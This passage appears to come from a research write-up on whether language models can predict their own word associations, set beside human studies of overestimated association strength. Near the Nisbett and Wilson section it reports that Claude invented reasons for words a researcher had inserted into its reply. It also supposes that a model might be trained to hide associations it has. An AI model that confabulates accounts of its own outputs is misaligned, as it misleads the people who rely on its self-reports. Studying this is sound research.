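The estimated probability of a valid answer was above 98% for every model on both tests, so refusals don't explain Claude's interference. They don't explain Bai and colleagues' word association results either, because none of their models refused that task. Refusals are a more plausible explanation for the results of Bai and colleagues' decision test, where models refused about 20% of the time.

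GPT-5's low interference doesn't show that it lacks these associations. A capable model can follow the sorting rule regardless of what it associates with men and women. Bai and colleagues' test has no such rule, so the same model could still sort the words by stereotype.

The two-stage analysis also doesn't distinguish a model that lacks information about its associations from one that has learned not to state them. If training leads a model to answer "strongly disagree" to any stereotype, that answer is valid and passes the first stage.

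Self-prediction could help separate the two explanations, though none of these studies tried it. In a report session, a researcher could ask whether the model would write "Julia" or "Ben" after "office", and compare the reply with the model's actual choices. The researcher could repeat the test with neutral choices, such as whether the model would pair "towel" with "beach" or "forest". A model that has no access to its associations should predict both kinds of choice badly. A model trained not to state stereotypes should predict the neutral choices well, but its predictions for "Julia" and "Ben" should be more even than its actual choices.

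## How well do people judge word associations?

People can tell related words from unrelated ones, but they greatly overestimate how often others would respond to one word with a particular other word. In one experiment, students' estimates averaged about 50% when the true average was below 10%. In most of this research, people judge other people's associations, so it is only indirect evidence of how well they would predict their own.

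### Why people can't take the models' test

Someone who listed five words for "beach" a minute ago can simply remember them. Ezra and colleagues suggest waiting several days or having an identical twin make the prediction, but they tried neither.

Both substitutes change what the test measures. After a few days, people may still remember some of their words, so a high score could reflect memory as well as self-knowledge. A twin has no memory of the list but can't look into the other twin's mind, so a good prediction shows only that similar people have similar associations. Song and colleagues tried to control for this problem by comparing near-identical models.

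Twins would be a more useful comparison. If a twin can predict a person's list at least as well as that person can, there is little sign that people have privileged access to their own associations.

### Estimating how many people would give a word

Maki (2007), in *Judgments of associative memory*, had people rate pairs of cue and response words and compared the ratings with free association norms. On a 100-point scale, the ratings roughly followed a straight line:

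rating ≈ 50 + b × 100p,

where p is the share of people who give the response to the cue, and b is below 0.5. A perfect judge of p would start from 0 instead of 50 and have a b of 1.

*Illusions of Competence in Monitoring One’s Knowledge During Study* (Koriat and Bjork, 2005) cites norms in which 70.6% of people answered "lamp" with "light", but only 2.5% answered "find" with "seek". Maki's line predicts a rating of at most 50 + 0.5 × 70.6, or about 85, for lamp–light. For find–seek it predicts about 51, which is 20 times the true figure. The predicted ratings differ by at most 34 points, while the true figures differ by 68.

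Maki attributes the shallow slope to people's basic difficulty in telling association strengths apart, and the high starting point partly to a separate bias towards overestimating them. Making other possible responses easier to think of did not change the slope or the starting point.

Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006), in *Inflation of Conditional Predictions*, found much the same in Hebrew. They asked 30 students what percentage of people would say the second word of a pair as their first response to the first word. The 45 pairs came in three equal groups:

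| Pairs | People who gave the word | Students' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0% | 8.4% |
| Weakly associated | 4.4% | 62.1% |
| More strongly associated | 23.9% | 78.3% |

Every student overestimated on average, and the average estimate was too high for every pair. The correlation between a student's estimates and the true percentages averaged 0.64. But a third of the pairs were unrelated, and just recognising those would produce much of that correlation.

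The unrelated pairs don't fit Maki's line, which would put them at about 50. Estimates seem to jump as soon as two words have any connection and to rise more slowly after that.

Koriat and colleagues also checked whether people allow for competing answers. In the Hebrew norms, 49% of people answered "chimney" with "smoke" and 15% with "house". For 20 such cues, one group of students estimated how often people gave the most common answer, and another group did the same for the second most common. The two estimates added up to 142.9% on average, although the two answers made up 39.5% of responses. When each student judged both answers, a few minutes apart, the total was still 128.8%.

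To test whether thinking about other answers would reduce the error, the researchers asked some participants what percentage of people would *not* say the word. These estimates averaged 44.3%, which implies that 55.7% of people would say it. Participants who got the ordinary question estimated 63.6%, and the true figure was 14.1%, so most of the overestimate remained when the question was reversed. The result also counts against the idea that people just tend to give high numbers, because high answers to the reversed question would have implied that few people say the word.

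### Why seeing the word raises the estimate

People producing an association see only the cue, but people judging a pair also see the second word. Koriat and colleagues argue that the second word draws attention to the aspects of the cue that fit it. "Cheese" alone is more likely to bring to mind "mouse" or "cracker" than "cheddar", but when the two words appear together, "cheddar" seems like a natural response.

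Researchers can test whether the second word influences the judgment by leading back to the cue by using pairs whose association is much stronger in one direction. In English norms, 92% of people answer "cheddar" with "cheese", but only 5% answer "cheese" with "cheddar". If the second word has this effect, people should overestimate pairs in the weaker direction, such as cheese–cheddar, the most.

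The researchers used 60 such pairs in Hebrew, half in each direction. They also tried to correct the error by having some participants give their own associations before estimating. There were 20 people in each condition:

| | Strong direction (like cheddar–cheese) | Weak direction (like cheese–cheddar) |
|---|---|---|
| People who gave the word | 59.9% | 2.0% |
| Estimate, with no answer of one's own | 81.1% | 64.0% |
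| Estimate after giving one association | 80.0% | 47.1% |
| Estimate after giving two associations | 87.3% | 44.1% |
| Estimate after giving two other associations with the pair in view | 82.6% | 55.8% |

When participants didn't answer first, they overestimated the weak direction by a factor of 32 and the strong direction by a factor of 1.4. A general tendency to overestimate rare events can't explain this, because participants gave the unrelated pairs, which were even rarer, an average estimate of only 8.1%.

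Giving their own answer first helped participants less than one might expect. In the weak direction, those who gave one association produced the listed word less than 5% of the time, which suggests that the norms weren't simply wrong for these students. Yet even when they had just said something else, they thought 45.7% of people would say the listed word.

Giving two associations worked no better than giving one. It worked less well if participants could already see the pair, perhaps because the listed word led them to similar answers or made others harder to think of. This is a reason to keep the option words in a word association test hidden until participants have finished any list of their own.

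The error is hard to remove by other means too. Koriat (2008), in *Alleviating inflation of conditional predictions*, found that paying people for accuracy didn't help, while having them first judge several possible outcomes helped somewhat. Having two people agree on an estimate helped most. It worked even after they had made their own estimates alone, and it also improved the estimates they later made individually for new items.

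### The same effect on predicted memory

Seeing an answer can also make people too confident that they will remember it. Koriat and Bjork had 20 students study word pairs and, right after each pair, predict how likely they were to recall the second word when they later saw only the first. The associations were much stronger in one direction than the other. In the norms, for example, people respond to "kittens" with "cats" 72% of the time, but to "cats" with "kittens" only 2% of the time.

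Students predicted similar recall for word pairs in both directions of association, but they remembered much less in the weak direction. For pairs in the strong direction, they predicted 78.1% recall and achieved 78.8%. For pairs in the weak direction, they predicted 75.7% and achieved 60.3%.

The students in this experiment predicted whether they would remember a word they had studied, which is related to predicting whether they would have thought of it unprompted, but not the same. Unlike the experiments on other people's answers, this one shows people misjudging *themselves*. The error is much smaller, at about 15 percentage points instead of 62, probably because studying a pair makes its second word easier to produce.

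The effect varies in strength. In another of their experiments, pairs with a weak association in the norms did not significantly inflate predictions, although the researchers had expected them to. Koriat and Bjork showed in *Illusions of competence during study can be remedied by manipulations* that the bias also shrinks when people have experience of the test or make their predictions some time after studying.

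### Do models make the same mistake?

Models in the association test also saw the cue and the option words together, and they overestimated how many of the words they would produce. This suggests that they may make the same error as people, particularly because Taboo cards favour words that lead back to the keyword, as "Pooh" leads to "bear", and people make their largest errors on such pairs.

The numbers can't be compared directly because the two tasks differ. The students in Koriat and colleagues' study estimated how many people would give a word as their *first* response, while the models said yes or no to whether a word was among *five* of their own. A word is more likely to appear in a list of five than to come first, so a yes from a model is easier to justify than a high estimate from a student.

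People and models can also make similar errors for different reasons. The explanation for people's errors is that the second word changes how they think about the cue. A model also processes the two words together, but no one has tested whether this causes it to answer yes.

The human experiments suggest how to find out. A researcher could offer a model "cheddar" as an option for the cue "cheese", and "cheese" as an option for "cheddar". If the model says it would produce both about equally often but lists only one of them, it is judging whether the words are related and ignoring the direction. The researcher could also ask how likely "sand" is to be the model's *first* associate of "beach", then ask the same about "waves" in a separate session. Only one word can come first, so probabilities that add up to more than 100% would show that the model makes the same error as people, without it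 having to list any associations.

### Judging people in general and judging oneself

How often a person gives a particular response can be very different from how often people in general give it. Someone who always responds to "chimney" with "house" should say 100% when asked how often they give that response, but 15% when asked how often other people do.

People can also look at the cue, notice which word comes to mind, and report it, which works better for predicting their own associations than other people's. This is the human equivalent of a model running the task internally before it reports. The method should work well if the cue appears alone, but an option word beside the cue could interfere. In Koriat and colleagues' informal trial with ten paid participants, three said they had trouble ignoring the second word of a related pair, although they thought they would probably have said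 something else if they had seen only the cue.

How well the method can work depends on how often people repeat their responses to the same word. In 1879, Francis Galton tested himself on the same list of words several times and was surprised by how often the same ideas came back. The twin study by Fitzpatrick and colleagues found that people have stable personal styles of association, but a person can have a consistent style without giving the same word twice.

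Some repetition would occur even if people had no lasting associations of their own. Suppose each answer were a random draw from the norms. The probability of giving the same answer on two occasions would then be

Σ p(w)², where p(w) is the share of people who answer the cue with w.

For "chimney", the answers "smoke" and "house" contribute 0.49² + 0.15², or about 26%, to the chance that two people give the same answer. The remaining answers add at most another 5 points, since none is more common than "house". If people who took the test twice repeated their answer to "chimney" much more than 31% of the time, and weren't just remembering the first test, they would have individual associations that they could know about.

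### Knowing the word without knowing why

Even people who can predict their associations may not know what causes them. In a 1977 study by Nisbett and Wilson, participants memorised word pairs, including ocean–moon, and later had to name a detergent. Learning that pair made them more likely to say "Tide", but when asked why they chose it, they rarely mentioned the word pairs. They gave other reasons, such as how well known the brand was.

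Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their answers and instead offer plausible explanations. Claude did something similar when it invented reasons for words that a researcher had put in its reply.

Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that participants had no fair chance to identify the cause. The influence of the word pairs appears only when researchers compare groups that learned different pairs, and no participant could see that comparison. Some participants would have said "Tide" anyway, and for them the brand's fame may have been the right explanation.

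The objection weakens the conclusion about causes but matters little for self-prediction. A person can correctly predict that they will say "Tide" and be wrong about why, so a test of predicted associations should score only the word.

### A human version of the test

A better human test would use both of Ezra and colleagues' substitutes and measure how much people's answers vary. It could run as follows:

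1. Participants list five associates for each of 100 cues. They return a month later and list them again, which shows how often each person repeats a word and gives a rough noise ceiling.

2. After another month, they see option words for half of the cues and say which ones they would list. The options include words they listed both times, words they never listed but other people often do, and unrelated words. Some of the popular words should be like "cheddar" for "cheese", which people are especially likely to overestimate.

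3. Participants also mark any word they remember writing, so that the researchers can score those words separately.

4. A few weeks later, they list associates for all 100 cues once more. If option words turn up in these lists more often than before, seeing them has probably changed the answers. The cues without options show how much the lists change anyway.

5. A twin or close friend and a stranger predict the same lists. Each participant also says which words most people would list.

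The last question matters because some people guess higher than others. When Koriat and colleagues' participants judged two sets of pairs, each participant's average estimates for the two sets correlated at 0.65. Someone who says they would produce many of the words may therefore say that other people would produce just as many.
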